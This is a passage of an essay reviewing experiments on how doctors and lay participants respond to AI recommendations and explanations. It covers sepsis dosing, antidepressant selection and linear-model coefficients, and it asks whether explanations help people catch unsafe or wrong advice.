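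Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations added nothing. The recommendation alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as it could, the chart may have been too basic, or the doctors may have fallen into a habit over many similar cases. Some participants also complained that the inputs on the chart made no physiological sense. Each reason would need a different remedy, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

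### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

A more realistic experiment tested whether doctors can catch dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, choosing doses for each one before and after seeing the AI's advice.

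The researchers had invented the advice. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Each came with four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the AI's estimate
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

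The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe doses also includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the dose.

This means that about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead and about 44 of the 152 safe ones would not. Some of the 44 may have been reasonable disagreements, since the physicians' own first choices also varied widely.

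This was a fairly easy test of error detection because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had already chosen their own doses to compare them with. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the results don't show how many unsafe doses the physicians would have stopped without the explanations.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the explanations had protected any of them from bad advice.

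The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Looks at the explanations rose by 25% in unsafe cases, close to the 37% rise for the whole screen, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably. Looking is also an imperfect sign of use, because a confusing chart can hold someone's attention longer than a helpful one. As in the earlier experiment, physicians' ratings of the explanations didn't match their behaviour, measured here by how often they looked at the explanations.

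The physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They may have noticed only that the recommended dose was far from their own, which doesn't require understanding the AI's reasons.

Colleagues influenced physicians' decisions in both directions. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the dose, and two junior physicians gave in. But junior physicians also asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. When those requests are counted, the two groups stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe doses, 94% and 91%.

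### Taking part of the advice

Doctors can also accept part of a recommendation and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and picked moments when its recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

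Each clinician treated the first patient without the AI. For the second, they saw only the AI's recommendation, and for the third, they saw the recommendation and a SHAP chart of influential measurements. For the fourth, the recommendation came with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the AI's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it.

On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the bare recommendation. But they made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, and 33% of the time without seeing its advice. Because the versions always came in the same order, growing familiarity with the AI could have affected these comparisons.

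By this measure the advice had little effect, but in the recordings twelve clinicians "negotiated" with it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by changing a dose. Another seven ignored the AI, three either accepted a recommendation in full or made their own decision, and two accepted some part of the advice every time. A simple count would record disagreement for one clinician who thought a recommended vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they didn't work.

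The SHAP chart also explained why a patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should receive the recommended treatment. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each. One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors. A model that is linear at each step would avoid this gap because its weights apply directly to the treatment decision.

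*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, April 2026) looks more closely at how information changes a doctor's thinking. Twenty-five physicians in specialist training thought aloud about four complex sepsis cases, three with different AI displays and one without. The paper argues that reliance is too narrow an idea, because a display can help doctors who reject its advice.

In one case, several displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw such a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

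In another case, a display listed the patient's unusual features, including a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown no current problem. Four of the five physicians who saw this display looked into the contradiction and concluded that the valve problem had resolved and the patient could tolerate more fluid. The AI would have recommended the opposite. None of the six physicians without AI gave this patient more than a litre.

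The display's closest equivalent to an ordinary feature explanation, a list of the features that made a patient similar to others, had no visible influence. Physicians seemed to care more about what was unusual in a case than about what was typical. Only five or six physicians saw each case with each display, so these patterns need further testing, and they don't show that the resulting decisions were better.

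### Good decisions from poor advice

The largest of these sepsis experiments did measure the quality of decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need help.

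In a preregistered experiment, the researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Each physician received one of three types of advice, which differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physician. Those who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the recommendations would have led to it in only 31.8%. Physicians who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the optimal treatment in 42.9%.

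Much of this success came from disagreeing with the recommendations. Even if the physicians had followed every optimal recommendation, that would account for only 31.8 of the 56.3 percentage points. They must have gained the other 24.5 by choosing the optimal treatment when the recommendation was poor, which they did for at least 36% of the poor recommendations (24.5 out of 68.2). If they had followed every recommendation, their success rate would have been only 31.8%.

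Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendations probably helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The comparison with 31.8% doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the physicians did better than the advice. They might have done equally well without it. The comparison between types of advice is stronger evidence, and it also goes against the hope that doctors reason better when a system gives them information and leaves the conclusion to them.

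### When the advice is wrong

In other experiments, doctors have coped less well with wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (poor). The simulated system was right in two-thirds of cases.

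Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a placebo, a sentence that merely mentioned the patient's diagnosis codes. A third kind listed four features of the patient's history, and a fourth gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who sleep badly. Without any advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice, their scores were:

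| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores whatever the explanation. The lowest score, 0.262, came with the feature list and was significantly below the unaided 0.357. But its difference from the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that feature lists did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, and provides only weak evidence that they made it more harmful.

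Across all types of explanation, correct advice raised clinicians' average score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. With effects of that size, a system would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering the average score. This one was right 67% of the time, and clinicians averaged 0.356 with its advice, almost exactly what they scored alone. The 68% figure is only a rough estimate, because the gain from correct advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

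Clinicians' self-reports were again a misleading guide to their choices. Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

Experiments on diagnosis had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues describe one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. This is discouraging because a main purpose of explanations is to expose models that rely on the wrong information.

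In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery, then saw a system's result alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily with the clinical explanation. This would help doctors who ignore good advice, but persuasive wording could also lead them to accept bad advice, and acceptance rates alone don't show whether the advice they accepted was good.

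Fluent explanations don't necessarily improve accuracy. The trade publication DHInsights reports a study in which diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations written by a language model and by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement.

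### Seeing a linear model's coefficients

These clinical experiments did not use the coefficients of a linear model as explanations. The closest evidence on coefficients comes from a study of apartment pricing by members of the public. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered online experiments with a total of 3,800 participants.

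Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The prediction was the same in every version for nearly all the apartments, so differences in how participants behaved had to come from how the model was presented.

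People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at working out what the model would predict, so visible coefficients did improve simulatability. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following it would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected one of its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by an implausible $700,000.

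The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted participants from the strange layout. Participants who did not see the coefficients also tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the layout. They therefore expected a lower prediction, which may have kept their own estimates lower.

The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a red warning about the unusual combination of rooms. The warning helped people correct the model whether or not they could see its coefficients.

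A model that is linear at each step can make the same kind of mistake, as with the earlier rule about fever and white cells. It will tend to be wrong on unusual combinations of measurements, and showing its weights could make those combinations harder to notice.

The length of the display also matters. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The antibiotic model has seven measurements and an intercept, so its display would be about as long.

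In a pilot, people who saw the model's two fixed coefficients began to guess close to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had memorised the coefficients. A doctor could not do that with weights that are different for each patient and day.

Doctors know more about creatinine than most people know about Manhattan property, so a model's coefficients may distract them less. Coefficients are also useful outside patient care. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by using the coefficients to see where the model would fail. An auditor with time to think could find a clinical model's weak points the same way, even if the coefficients would distract a doctor on a ward round.

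### Why the results conflict

Doctors stopped most of the unsafe sepsis doses but chose worse antidepressants after receiving wrong advice. Clinical wording made advice more acceptable, but a chart of important inputs did not change sepsis doses. These results differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes, namely whether doctors accepted the advice, changed the dose or made the correct choice. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

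The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. Someone who plans to give a modest dose of a vasopressor can easily see that an enormous one is wrong. The wrong antidepressant was harder to notice. In one example, venlafaxine was listed with reasonable alternatives for a patient whose history of heart disease made it a poor choice. Explanations add little when an error is obvious, so a fair test needs errors that a doctor could plausibly miss.

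When clinicians see a model's advice may matter as much as the explanation. The physicians in the simulated ward decided on a dose before they saw the advice, while the clinicians choosing antidepressants saw the patient and the recommendation together. The apartment experiment suggests that people correct errors more easily when they have first made their own independent judgement. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own plan first, whatever kind of model it uses, though this would take time and might annoy them.

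An explanation that only repeats what is already on the chart gives a doctor no reason to change a decision, but an unexpected fact or a treatment the doctor hadn't considered can change it. This would help explain why an ordinary feature list had so little effect on experienced intensive-care doctors, who already knew that blood pressure mattered in sepsis.

Several findings of no effect come from small samples. Nineteen physicians were too few to show whether unsafe advice made them study the explanations more. The 2023 sepsis experiment had 86 doctors, so its finding that explanations added no influence is firmer, but it applies only to one simple chart. We don't yet know whether a clearer or more relevant explanation would help.

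### Showing how the system did on similar patients

A display can show how often a system has been right instead of explaining how it reached its advice. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

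Knowing a system's accuracy for particular groups of patients should help doctors more than knowing only its overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those on dialysis. A doctor who knows only the first figure has no reason to be more careful with a dialysis patient. A doctor who also knows the second can tell when to be careful, as appropriate reliance requires.

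Participants in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. This is the opposite of several of the experiments above, where explanations improved ratings without changing what people did. The participants may not have been clinicians, so the result needs testing with doctors and real treatment decisions.

For each new patient, a hospital could use software to find past patients with similar measurements and histories and report how often the system was right about them. This would work for any model, including a black box. The hospital would have to decide what counts as similar. A strict definition may leave few cases to count. If the system was right for 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A looser definition would give a more precise figure, but for patients who are less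 like the new one.

It is also hard to say what makes a treatment policy right. A hospital can check an alert by seeing whether the patient deteriorated, but a policy's agreement with past doctors doesn't show that its recommendations are right. Reliable figures for a policy would have to come from a trial in which some patients received the recommended treatment. The doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment also preferred trial evidence, rating the importance of randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5 and observational studies at 3.01.
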